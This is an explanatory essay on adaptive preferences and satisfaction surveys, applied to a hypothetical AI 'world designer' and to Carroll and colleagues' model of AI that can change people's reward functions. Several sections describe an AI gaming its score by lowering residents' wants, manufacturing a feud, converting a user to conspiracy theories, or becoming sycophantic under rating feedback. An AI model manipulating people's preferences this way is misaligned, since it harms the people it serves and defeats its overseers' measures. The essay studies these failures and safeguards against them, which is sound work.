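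*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* identifies a more specific fault, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their new preferences. Suppose Kamala has always wanted to be healthy. When she was younger, this meant walking to the next village without pain, and now it means getting through the housework. She can still say truthfully that she has what she always wanted, because "healthy" has come to mean less. An interviewer could find this out by asking how far she can walk, without telling her what she ought to value. An interviewer who checked Ines in the same way would find no such change, because she meant the same thing by "a beautiful sound" before and after she took up the viola.

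### Who decides that a preference is adaptive?

Any test that lets outsiders discount people's answers is open to abuse. Disabled people often say that their lives are good and that they wouldn't want to be different, and others often assume they have merely made the best of a bad situation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this assumption. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference* (2009), she argues that disability is in no way a sub-optimal feature, although having one can be a harm in a restricted sense.

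If she is right, the charge of adaptation often fails. On Sen and Nussbaum's approach, a preference is adaptive only if someone has settled for something worse. Suppose the town's piano tuner has been blind from birth and says he wouldn't take sight if the designer offered it. His contentment doesn't show that he has settled for less. Nor does the fact that he has never seen, since most sighted people formed their preferences without ever having been blind. To dismiss his answer, the builders would need independent evidence that blindness itself makes his life worse, apart from the effects of badly designed streets and patronizing neighbours.

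Barnes's argument doesn't extend to Kamala's two meals a day, because there is ample independent evidence that hunger is bad for people. But many cases are less clear, and outsiders are likely to see adaptation in any way of life they wouldn't want for themselves. Critics have accused Western feminists of treating women in poorer countries as dupes of patriarchy, whose opinions others may ignore.

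The philosopher Jessica Begon offers a partial solution by distinguishing two meanings of "adaptive". Calling a person's preference adaptive can mean that it is a poor guide to what is best for her, or that it is a poor guide to what society owes her. Only the first meaning casts doubt on her rationality. Suppose a wheelchair user has lost interest in the library because it has steps. She may be right that her life is fine without it, but the town still owes her a ramp. *Disability, rationality, and justice* makes the same distinction and treats all adaptive preferences as lacking autonomy, but only those that are a poor guide to wellbeing as irrational.

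This answers the insult better than it answers the charge of paternalism, because somebody still has to decide what society owes people, and the decision may go against what they say they want. How much this matters depends on what is done with the decision. Building a ramp leaves the wheelchair user free to ignore the library, and ending the ban on widows at weddings leaves Kamala free to stay at home. Forcing either of them to go would be much harder to defend. Sen also warns against seeing women as patients instead of agents, and hopes that their own political activity will change how people perceive their needs and claims.

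An AI designer would be a particularly bad judge of which preferences are adaptive. If Ines complained that the town had no newspaper, the designer could call this a habit from her old life that she would soon lose. If she later stopped complaining, it could count her silence as contentment. Both interpretations would improve the designer's score, so someone with no stake in the ratings should decide which preferences are adaptive.

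### Lowering satisfaction's price

Schulz (2014) compares changing the world to satisfy one's desires with adapting those desires to the world as it is. A world designer can do both on someone else's behalf, and its score may be the same whichever it chooses.

Suppose satisfaction is the share of a person's wants that she can fulfil. Ines wants eight things and has five of them. Providing a sixth takes the designer 10 units of resources, while getting her to stop wanting something takes 1.

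| What the designer does | Things Ines wants | How many of them she has | Satisfaction | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 5 | 63% | 0 |
| Provides the missing three | 8 | 8 | 100% | 30 |
| Gets her to stop wanting those three | 5 | 5 | 100% | 3 |
| Gets her to stop wanting five things and withdraws two that she had | 3 | 3 | 100% | 5, less what it saves on the two |

If upkeep is expensive, the last row may cost the least. The measure gives no reason to prefer the second row, where Ines has the most.

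The figures in this example are invented, and for many wants they would be reversed. In a simulation, adding a second concert hall might take almost no effort, whereas talking Ines out of music could take years. The designer has little reason to make people want less of what it can easily supply. The wants that are hardest to satisfy depend on something outside its control, such as an honest audience, an important discovery, or the company of a particular person who would rather live elsewhere. If the designer tries to reduce any wants, it will probably be these. It would be much easier to get Ines to stop thinking about her brother than to arrange a reunion that he also wants.

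The way the designer searches also affects which options disappear. If the town's designer judged each change by that night's ratings, it would reopen a closed concert hall as soon as ratings fell, even if residents would have adapted within a year. But it could raise ratings immediately by removing reminders of what people lack, for example by dropping travel programmes from the evening schedule or seating a visitor who talks about a livelier town at an empty table. A designer that planned years ahead could also close the hall and wait for residents to adapt. Children born in the town wouldn't need time to adapt, because they would never have heard an orchestra.

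### Deprivation by poverty and by design

Poor people adapt to shortages that may be impossible to end quickly. Sen says it makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and limit their desires to what seems feasible, since this can protect them from serious disappointment. Adapting this way is reasonable, but the resulting contentment does not prove that their circumstances are acceptable.

In a designed world, adapting may be equally sensible for the residents, but the designer chose their circumstances and so can't use them as an excuse. If it could have opened the concert hall but lowered Ines's expectations instead, her contentment is evidence of what it did to her. We can criticize the designer for this without calling Ines irrational. Begon's distinction helps here because a resident can have sound preferences and still have a claim to more than she asks for.

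The difference between poverty and a designed world is one of degree. Families and communities imposed many of the restrictions on widows, and some people benefited when widows accepted them. But nobody in Singur controlled all of a widow's options, collected her satisfaction score and gained whenever it rose, as a world designer would. The residents of a designed world might also be healthy and comfortable, which would make their loss harder to recognize as deprivation.

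Suppose everyone in the town is well fed, safe and surrounded by friends. The library stocks only cheerful novels, nobody plays anything harder than a folk song, and residents have no say in what the designer changes. Nobody minds. The accounts disagree about whether anything is wrong:

- **Nussbaum** would condemn the town most clearly. Her list includes imagination and thought, and control over one's environment, and the town fails to provide these however pleasant it is.
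- **Sen** would refuse to accept the ratings as an answer and would ask what the residents are able to do and be. He would have several complaints, but without a fixed list the verdict depends on how much weight the missing capabilities deserve.
- **Elster** would find sour grapes in residents who missed difficult music until the frustration wore them down. He would not find them in people who grew up without it and never felt frustrated. If the designer had deliberately talked people out of their ambitions, his objection would be to manipulation, which he treats as a separate problem.
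- **Khader** might have no complaint about adaptive preferences. Her definition is about basic flourishing, and people can probably flourish at that level on folk songs and cheerful novels.
- **Bruckner** would leave it to the residents' own appraisal, and most of them would approve of the town.

Accounts that philosophers developed to deal with severe poverty are therefore an uncertain guide to lives that are comfortable but narrow. Khader's definition rightly sets a low threshold, since a higher one would let outsiders interfere in many more lives. But an AI designer that can supply almost anything could keep residents above that threshold and still withhold most of what people have ever cared about. Its builders need to hold it to a more demanding standard than anyone should apply to the residents.

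The builders could forbid the AI designer to remove certain options regardless of satisfaction ratings, such as contact with outsiders, access to uncensored books and a vote on major changes. Nussbaum's approach suggests such a list, and the builders could enforce it without judging anyone's state of mind. It would rule out some of the easiest ways to lower expectations. But the designer could comply and still discourage people from using these options, for example by stocking a library with uncensored books and keeping the reading room unpleasantly cold.

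After ten years, Ines may be so well adjusted to the narrow town that moving to a livelier one would make her miserable. That would be a good reason not to move her by force, but it wouldn't show that the narrow town had been a good choice for her when she arrived. Over the same ten years in the livelier town, she might have become equally attached to a much fuller life.

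## Do satisfaction surveys hide what people have lost?

If people adjusted completely to whatever they had, the very poor would be as satisfied as everyone else, and people who lost their health or their job would soon be as satisfied as before. Social scientists can check both predictions using interviews with people in extreme poverty and surveys that have followed thousands of others year after year, including some who became disabled or unemployed.

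### Three reasons for the same answer

Researchers usually measure life satisfaction by asking for a number from 0 to 10. In a well-known version, the Cantril ladder, 10 stands for "the best possible life for you" and 0 for the worst. The steps have no units, so people must decide for themselves what the best and worst lives would be.

Suppose Ines answers 7. Then she injures her left hand and has to give up the viola. When a researcher asks again a year later, she still answers 7.

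She was miserable at first after the accident, but her mood has since recovered, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. She may now feel as well as she did before, though she would still love to play.

Or she may have lowered her aspirations, which is the change that worried Sen. In that case, she enjoys her days slightly less than she used to, but she has stopped hoping to perform, and her life contains most of what she now wants.

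After three months in hospital among people with worse injuries, she may also have a more modest idea of the best possible life. By last year's standard she would rate her present life 5, but she now rates every life two points higher, so she answers 7. In this case she is less satisfied than she was, but her answer doesn't show it.

### Are very poor people satisfied?

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, in brothels where they worked, or on the streets. On average they were slightly dissatisfied with life as a whole but satisfied with particular parts of it. *Would you be happier homeless in Fresno, California or homeless in Calcutta* (2012), a blog post that quotes the book *Authentic Happiness*, gives scores for Calcutta's poor on a scale from 1 to 3:

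| What people rated | Average score |
|---|---|
| Morality | 2.56 |
| Food | 2.55 |
| Family | 2.50 |
| Friends | 2.40 |
| Income | 2.12 |
| Life as a whole | 1.93 |

Students at Calcutta University rated their lives 2.43 on average, so the two groups did differ on the overall question. The food score fits Sen's worry better. An official who used these scores to decide what to improve first would put food near the bottom of the list, whether or not people had enough to eat.

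People can report high satisfaction for reasons other than low expectations. Biswas-Diener and Diener suggest that people in the slums may get much of their satisfaction from strong social relationships. They later compared homeless people in three cities, and the World Database of Happiness lists their average mood scores as +0.46 for 67 pavement dwellers in Calcutta, −0.24 for 78 clients of a homeless service in Fresno, California, and +0.67 for 41 residents of a self-governing tent camp in Portland. The people in Calcutta and Portland may have had company that the people in Fresno lacked.

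These samples are small, and larger surveys often miss the very poor. About a quarter of the world's city dwellers live in informal settlements, but most comparative surveys draw mainly on wealthier people, according to *Life satisfaction and subjective well-being in urban slums of Gorakhpur, India*. Where good data exist, richer people are on average more satisfied than poorer people at any given time, and people in richer countries are on average more satisfied than people in poorer ones, as Prati and Senik (2026) note in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* Satisfaction scores therefore don't generally hide poverty, though they may understate it.

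### What happens to satisfaction after a loss

Comparing rich and poor people can't show how anyone adjusts, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Panel studies avoid this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly.

Poole (2022) found in British data that a severe but short-term disability lowers life satisfaction by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the year it begins. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, estimate that people who become disabled recover about 30 to 50 percent of their lost wellbeing, depending on the severity of the disability. If Ines's injury had taken her from 7 to 5, she would recover to between 5.6 and 6. Oswald and Powdthavee call their figures illustrative, and the recovery may be smaller. A different statistical analysis of two national panels, one of which they also used, shows no adaptation in life satisfaction.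 The larger panel included 679 people who became disabled, with an average of about seven years of answers afterwards.

In a 1978 study by Brickman and colleagues, people paralysed in accidents were significantly less happy than a comparison group, though happier than one might have expected, with an average above the middle of the scale. Many people have heard that accident victims soon become as happy as everyone else, a claim Prati and Senik trace to a misreading of this study.

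Whether reported satisfaction recovers depends on the kind of loss. Clark, Diener and colleagues used twenty years of German data and could not rule out complete adaptation to divorce, widowhood or a layoff, or to happy events such as marriage. But men who remained unemployed showed little sign of adapting. *Back to Baseline in Britain* reports similar results from eighteen years of British data, with people adapting quickly and completely to divorce and widowhood but not to unemployment. The results were similar with a twelve-question scale of psychological functioning, so they don't depend on a single satisfaction question.

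The widowhood result is a reason to doubt that these scores measure how much people still care about what they have lost. A widower whose satisfaction has returned to 7 might still want his wife back more than almost anything. If Ines grieved for her brother and has since recovered, her score won't show how much it would mean to her to learn that he is alive.

Burchardt (2004), in *One man's rags are another man's riches*, tested adaptation to income more directly. She used ten years of British data to compare how satisfied people were with their finances when they had the same current income but different past incomes. Over several years, people whose income had fallen were less satisfied than people who had always had the lower income. People whose income had risen were no more satisfied than people who had always had the higher income. People seem to get used to gains much more than to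 losses. Over a single year, however, people whose income had risen were also less satisfied than people whose income had stayed the same.

People may not adapt to every kind of success either. In *Happiness Adaptation to Income and to Status in an Individual Panel*, Di Tella, Haisken-DeNew and Macculloch followed 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000. They found evidence that people adapted to income changes within four years, but no clear evidence that people adapted to status changes.

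The strong claim that satisfaction conceals deprivation is therefore only partly right. Surveys usually register a lasting disability, long unemployment or a fall in income, though the scores may understate the damage. They are worse at revealing what people have never had. In Burchardt's results, people who have always lived on a low income complain less about it than people whose income has fallen to that level. In the town, a survey would probably show that something had happened to Ines when she lost the viola, but it would be much less likely to show that children born there had never heard an orchestra.

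### When 7 no longer means what it did

These studies mostly compare scores over time, so a change in how people use the scale can look like adaptation. People do use scales differently from one another. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured this with calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everyone. One such question might show everyone the same grey square and ask how dark it is from 0 to 100. Someone who rates the square high may also rate her life high. Among about 3,350 people recruited online, Benjamin and colleagues found substantial differences in scale use, which varied with demographic characteristics. A designer comparing two groups of residents could therefore mistake a habit of giving high numbers for a better life.

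Prati and Senik study how one population's use of a satisfaction scale changes over time. Average life satisfaction in the United States rose little between 1959 and 2008, although income per person almost tripled. One explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which people get used to higher incomes or raise their aspirations, and so end up no more satisfied. The other is that people did become more satisfied but raised their standard for rating their lives a 10.

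Prati and Senik use people's memories to separate real changes in their lives from changes in the standard they rate them by. In 1959, Americans rated their lives 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated their present lives 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier 5.92. If the 1964 respondents remembered 1959 correctly, they rated the same life 0.66 points lower than people had at the time.

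Some of this gap comes from memory error. When Prati and Senik surveyed Americans twice in January 2024, two weeks apart, people remembered their earlier satisfaction as 0.12 points lower than they had reported. The scale is unlikely to have changed in two weeks, so Prati and Senik treat 0.12 as the usual memory error. Subtracting it from the gap leaves 0.54 points. If the whole scale had moved by that amount, an answer of 6.81 in 1964 would be equivalent to 7.35 on the 1959 scale. Satisfaction would then have risen by 0.77 points instead of 0.23.

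Repeating the adjustment up to 2008 roughly doubles average satisfaction, or multiplies it by about 2.5 if the top of the scale rose while the bottom stayed fixed. Prati and Senik don't believe either figure, because their method attributes the whole remaining gap to a change in how people use the scale. Taking the raw scores at face value assumes that no such change occurred. They think the truth probably lies between the raw and adjusted results.

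The same method can uncover a loss. Ukrainians reported about the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the war, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered their lives five years earlier as much better, and the adjusted score fell by about two points. In Germany, people rated 2020, the first year of the pandemic, higher at the time than earlier years, but in 2022 they remembered it as worse.

The method's weak point is its reliance on memory. Prati and Senik assume that the average memory error is the same every year, but people who are happy now tend to remember more improvement than there was, while unhappy people tend to exaggerate how much things have worsened. Ukrainians living through a war might remember 2018 as better than it seemed at the time, in which case part of the hidden two-point fall would be memory error. War had plainly made many lives worse, but the method can't measure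 exactly how much.

The other tests of the adjusted score are encouraging but not decisive. In a British panel of 990 people, it matched people's reports of whether their lives had improved over the past year better than raw scores did. Some of that agreement is unsurprising, since the adjustment uses their own memories of that year. In German data from the 1980s, changes in the adjusted score also predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in the raw score did. People also seem to notice when their standards change. When Prati and Senik asked Americans whether their idea of the best possible life had changed over five years, 42 percent said it was higher, 20 percent said lower and the rest saw no change.

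### Why use satisfaction scores at all?

Governments still rely on these scores. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, 85 percent of countries with a national wellbeing framework include life satisfaction in it. Economists who use the scores can point to experiments in which people treat the steps on the scale as roughly equal, so going from 3 to 4 means about as much as going from 7 to 8. The scores also help predict what people do a year later. Benjamin and colleagues note in *From Happiness Data to Economic Conclusions* (2023) that economists use happiness data to learn about welfare or preferences when they lack data on choices. A designed world would often need happiness data, because residents can't choose anything the designer doesn't offer.

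Defenders can also reply to Sen, as a hedonist would, that if Ines has recovered and enjoys her days as much as ever, a score of 7 accurately measures how she feels. Asking her avoids relying on outsiders, who may think her life is worse than it is.

Some philosophers accept satisfaction as a measure of wellbeing under certain conditions. L. W. Sumner, for example, requires it to be informed and autonomous. Ines's delight at the simulated applause would fail the first condition, and contentment that the designer had talked her into would probably fail the second. Sumner's view supports informed, autonomous satisfaction more than it supports surveys, because a score of 7 alone doesn't show whether either condition is met.

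People also care about things other than their own satisfaction. Prati and Senik cite a study by Benjamin and colleagues that found that maximizing happiness explained people's choices in only about 80 percent of cases. Judged by satisfaction alone, the remaining choices would be mistakes, though some of them may reflect priorities that people would defend.

### Equivalent income

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and his co-authors have proposed ranking lives by people's own priorities instead of their contentment. Their measure, equivalent income, starts from a set of reference conditions, such as full health. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with those conditions, she would consider exactly as good as her actual life. When health is the only difference, this gives

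equivalent income = actual income − the most she would give up for full health.

Suppose three residents of the town have the following incomes and priorities. The piano tuner, as before, has been blind from birth and doesn't want sight.

| Resident | Satisfaction | Yearly income | Would give up for full health | Equivalent income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, with an injured hand | 8 | $30,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
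| The piano tuner | 7 | $22,000 | $0 | $22,000 |
| The cellist, in full health | 6 | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |

Ines ranks first by satisfaction and the cellist last, but equivalent income reverses the order. Ines may be cheerful by temperament or may have adjusted to her injury, but she would rather have $19,000 a year and a working hand than her present life. Equivalent income reflects that preference. It also doesn't count the piano tuner as badly off because of a condition he doesn't mind.

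Equivalent income handles two of the three causes well. As long as Ines still wants to play, neither a recovered mood nor a changed yardstick affects how much income she would give up for her hand. But if she has lost interest in playing and would give up nothing for her hand, her equivalent income rises to $30,000 and she moves to the top. A designer that aimed at equivalent income could therefore still raise its score by getting her to want less.

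Few people have ever had to decide what a working hand is worth to them, so their answers may be unreliable. Full health is a natural reference point, but friendship and freedom have no obvious equivalent, and changing the reference point can change who counts as worst off. Money may also mean little in a simulation where the AI supplies everything, so an observer could ask how many hours of free time a week Ines would give up, rather than how much money.

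### Telling the three causes apart

An independent observer trying to learn why Ines still answers 7 could ask her three more things. The first uses anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whose satisfaction everyone rates on the same scale. One might describe Marta, who has steady work, two close friends and painful arthritis, and who misses playing the piano. Marta's description stays the same every year, so if Ines rated her satisfaction 6 before the accident and 8 afterwards, Ines has probably changed how she uses the scale. Researchers developed vignettes mainly to compare how different people use scales, but repeating them can also reveal a change in one person.

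Next, the observer could ask how satisfied she was a year ago and compare her answer with the score she gave then. Prati and Senik recommend also asking about two weeks ago, to estimate the error in people's memories. Finally, the observer could ask whether she would choose a life like her present one or a life in which she can play again but has less of something else she values.

If only one cause were at work and her memory were perfect, the answers would look like this:

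| Why Ines still answers 7 | Her rating of Marta, previously 6 | Her rating of last year, previously 7 | Would she give up much to play again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She feels as well as before | 6 | 7 | Yes |
| She wants less | 6 | 7 | No |
| She has changed her yardstick | 8 | 9 | Yes |

Real answers would be harder to interpret, because all three causes can operate together. Ines might also judge Marta's life by Ines's own new aspirations, and so give Marta a higher rating. The vignettes should therefore spell out what Marta hopes for, and the observer should ask how satisfied Marta would be, not how satisfied Ines would be in her place. Asking Ines how she feels several times a day for a week would help show whether her mood has really recovered.

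If Ines wouldn't give anything up to play again, her refusal is also hard to interpret on its own, since the piano tuner would refuse sight for good reasons. The observer needs to know what she would have said before the accident. If she would once have given up ten hours a week to keep playing and now wouldn't give up one, her priorities have changed, and the observer can look into why.

The observer should collect the first answers before Ines moves into the town and keep them where the designer can't read or alter them. The vignettes need the same protection, because a designer that knew about Marta could introduce a similar neighbour and influence how Ines rates such a life. A child born in the town would have no earlier answers. Descriptions of other lives would help only if the child could understand what those lives offered, which is hard when, for example, the child has read about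 an orchestra but never heard one.

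## When the designer can change what people want: a formal model

A record of what Ines wanted before she moved into the town could show that the designer has changed her, but it wouldn't settle whether the designer should serve the wishes she arrived with or the ones she has now. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) put this question into mathematical form and compared eight answers to it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

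### A decision process in which the person can change

Researchers usually model an AI that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process. The process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

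The reward function in such a process never changes. Carroll and colleagues add a mental state: everything that affects the person's judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood. The AI's actions can now change the person as well as the world, and each mental state has its own reward function. The Ines who arrived in the town might score an evening in the bathhouse 2, while the Ines who has given up the viola scores it 10. Each can also score evenings that only the other would live through, so the model can represent someone who objects in advance to a future in which she is happily manipulated.

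Sometimes one policy is best by every view the person could come to hold, and the AI can follow it. If no policy is, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, and somebody has to decide whose scores count. They prove that once somebody has decided, one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary decision process with a single reward function, but the rewriting doesn't help anyone make the decision.

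### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his ordinary frame of mind. Each step on which the AI shows him conspiracy theories scores −100 under his original preferences, even if he has become a believer by then, and +100 under his preferences as a believer.

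Suppose the AI adds up real-time scores, which means that it scores each step by the view Bob holds when the step begins. The first exposure scores −100 and the rest score +100 each, so over H steps

total for always influencing Bob = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

In another example, which Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, doing nothing scores 10 a step by the original view. With that figure, the totals for Bob are:

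| Steps (H) | Always influence Bob | Always leave him alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone from three steps onwards, and this would still be true if leaving him alone scored 0. Recommender systems that plan ahead to maximize engagement work roughly this way, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

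In the mathematically identical example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but exercise energizes her, and once energized she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, though some would call the nudges paternalistic. But no rule that uses only the scores and the effects of each action can treat the two cases differently.

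This is a serious problem for a world designer, because a music teacher who inspires a reluctant child could produce the same pattern of scores as neighbours who make Ines ashamed of her ambition. The model could include more information, such as whether the change came from exercise or from falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on leaving such details out, but they doubt that anyone could collect everything relevant in practice.

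### Can scores from different states of mind be added up?

Someone could defend the real-time total by saying that, if the numbers are right, Bob's later satisfaction outweighs his earlier objection. A hedonist should accept this if the scores measure pleasure. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding the scores assumes a point means the same to both versions of Bob. If each version could choose its numbers knowing how the AI would use them, each would keep raising its own to outweigh the other's.

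They also construct a case in which maximizing the real-time total goes against every view the person could hold. Suppose the designer can give Ines a tonic that makes her score more generously. The effect lasts until she misses a day.

| Ines's state of mind | Score for a day without the tonic | Score for a day with it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5 | 0 |
| Generous | 25 | 20 |

Ines would rather go without the tonic in both states of mind. Leaving her alone for ten days gives a total of 50. But if the designer gives her the tonic for nine days and stops on the tenth, the total is 185, with 0 on the first day, 20 on each of the next eight and 25 on the last. If these numbers are her reports, the tonic may only have changed how she uses the scale. If they measure pleasure, a hedonist could still recommend the tonic, but would have to overrule Ines in both states of mind.

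### Keeping people as they were

The obvious alternative is to score everything by the view Bob held at the start. The AI then has no reason to convert him. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he came to doubt them by chance, it would draw him back in. This is preference lock-in, in which an AI holds someone to their initial preferences. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because once his preferences are locked in, he will say that he wants to stay as he is.

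Suppose Ines moved to the town just after hearing that her brother had died, and asked never to talk about her family again. A designer that scored everything by what she wanted when she arrived would still steer conversations away from her family ten years later, even if she now longed to talk about her brother.

Scoring by the starting view can also give the AI a reason to change people, even though their later views don't count toward the score. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it. An assistant that scores everything by Derek's original ambition gets him writing and keeps him at it, even though every step scores −10 by his new view.

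### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an AI should maximize when preferences can change. The table shows what an AI following each one would do to Bob, if he starts out sceptical, and to Derek.

| Notion | How it scores a policy | Bob | Derek | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the view held at that step | Converted | Left alone | Rewards creating views that are easier to satisfy |
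| Final reward | Every step by the view held at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Every step by the view held at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Locks in starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the view the person would have held without the AI | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Gives up on improving people's views beyond how they would develop anyway |
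| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI may not alter how views develop | Left alone | Left alone | Rules out welcome changes too |
| Myopic reward | Only the present step, by the present view | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Allows influence that pays at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | Every step by one view that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the view | Depends on the view | Somebody has to choose the view, and the AI may still push people away from it |
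| ParetoUD | Accepts only policies that every reachable view rates at least as highly as doing nothing | Left alone | Left alone | Often allows nothing except doing nothing |

Idealized preferences would come under privileged reward, with the chosen view being the one a person would hold under better conditions.

The argument for final reward is that people often understand their lives better in hindsight. But it also rewards converting Bob, even when there is only one step, because once he is a believer he approves of having become one. For Derek, the best policy by this measure is to push him into poetry until the last step and then stop, presumably because he goes back to admiring the poet's life once he no longer has to live it.

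The town's nightly rating is close to final reward with a one-day horizon, because Ines gives her score at bedtime, after the day has affected her. The thumbs-up clicks that helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025 also came after each answer. A rating like this can immediately reward an AI for changing someone's mind, even if the AI has no long-term plan.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. UD stands for "unambiguously desirable", which means that the person wouldn't rate the policy below doing nothing under any view they could reach. Among the policies that pass this test, the AI chooses one that it can't improve according to one view without making it worse according to another. In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, like Taylor now, prefer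 either career to staying stuck. The AI may therefore encourage either one. But it must leave Bob alone, because the sceptic rates any exposure below doing nothing.

Under the two notions that leave both Bob and Derek alone, the AI does nothing. Constrained real-time reward also allows only inaction in most of the paper's other examples. That would make an AI tutor or therapist useless, since people go to them to change. Carroll and colleagues conclude that every notion they tried either permits unwanted influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

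Their conclusion is weaker than an impossibility proof, because they tested only eight notions on a few small examples with invented scores, and a ninth might do better. But they also assumed that the AI already knows every state of mind a person could reach and how to bring it about. A real designer would have a harder task, since it would have to learn this from imperfect evidence. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people regularly help friends whose wishes change, and mostly do it acceptably without a general theory.

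### Why planning less far ahead helps only partly

Under real-time reward, influencing Bob earns the AI more reward only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so its developers could limit it to two as a simple precaution. A short planning horizon also rules out any manipulation that takes longer than the horizon to carry out.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and the AI can't reverse the change from one to the other. If the AI can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than any policy could get from the unchanged one, an AI that maximizes real-time reward will change the person once its planning horizon is long enough.

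But clickbait works in a single step, and its harm appears later, when users lose trust in what the system recommends. A longer horizon can therefore remove the incentive to use it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. The danger may also lie at intermediate horizons. Suppose the designer could get Ines hooked on the feud between her neighbours and couldn't stop once it had started. An ordinary night scores 1. The first two nights of the feud score −10 each, because she finds it unpleasant. The third night scores 9, the fourth 8, and each later night one point less as the novelty wears off. These numbers come from one of the paper's abstract examples.

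| Nights the designer plans ahead | Total with the feud | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

A designer that plans 6 to 15 nights ahead will start the feud, but one that plans 5 or 16 will leave Ines alone. Each kind of influence has its own range of planning horizons, so a horizon that rules out one kind may encourage another. If a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, its system could start forming habits in users.

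It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016 YouTube chose one video at a time, but it picked the one it predicted would lead to the most viewing over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices will approach those of a system that plans the whole session. The town's builders could create the same problem if they let the designer choose one change a night but had it judge each change by its predicted effect on next year's ratings.

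### A resident with no earlier self

Several of the eight notions compare what the AI does with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues also define influence this way, as any difference from how a person's views would have developed if the AI had never acted. We can imagine Ines's life continuing outside the town, but the comparison is harder to make for Tomas, who is twenty and was born there. The designer chose his neighbours, his school and the books in the library, and he has never heard an orchestra.

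For Tomas, "doing nothing" could mean several things. It could mean that the designer left the town exactly as it was on the day he was born, but then everything the designer had already built would count as natural. It could also mean that the builders never made the town, in which case he might have grown up somewhere else with different friends, or his parents might never have met. What natural shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD each require of the designer depends on which meaning the builders choose.

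Initial reward avoids the comparison, but it requires a person to have preferences at the start. Tomas had no opinion about orchestras as a newborn. By the age of twelve he had opinions, but the designer had been shaping them for twelve years, and applying initial reward at that point would lock in the designer's influence.

Carroll and colleagues recognize that it can be hard to say what doing nothing would mean in practice, and they advise extra caution about influence where this is especially hard. This advice is sensible for anyone deciding whether to build such a town, but once Tomas lives there, every choice the designer makes will influence him.

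### Penalizing unnatural changes

In 2022 Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed penalizing a recommender system when it shifts users' preferences in unnatural ways. They counted a shift as natural if it would have happened to a user who saw random recommendations. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin call the reasoning promising but the execution lacking. Users sometimes welcome a recommender's effect on their tastes, and a penalty based only on the size or naturalness of a shift can't distinguish welcome shifts from unwelcome ones.

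The penalty could still protect Ines to some extent. If random evenings would have left her as keen on the viola as ever, a designer that talked her out of it would incur the penalty. But random choices protect Tomas much less, because they come from a collection the designer assembled. If the library has only cheerful novels, a random selection will never include a tragedy, and a dislike of sad books will look natural.

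The penalty could even make earlier damage harder to undo. Suppose new builders took over and wanted Tomas to hear some difficult music. If he came to love it, his tastes would differ greatly from those he would have developed under random choices from the old collection, so the designer would incur a penalty for broadening them.

### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. The feud is a guilty pleasure for Ines because she enjoys it but wishes she didn't. She may also want to acquire a taste, just as one of the researchers would like to enjoy mushrooms. People also care about how their preferences change. Ines might be glad to discover jazz through a friend's records but object if the designer had arranged the friendship for that purpose.

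A system that could predict how a recommendation would change someone could ask for their permission first. Ashton and Franklin compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show people its estimate of what they like and let them correct it. If Diana said she wanted to become someone who exercises and Bob said he didn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, the system would treat them differently because of their own answers, which the original model can't represent directly.

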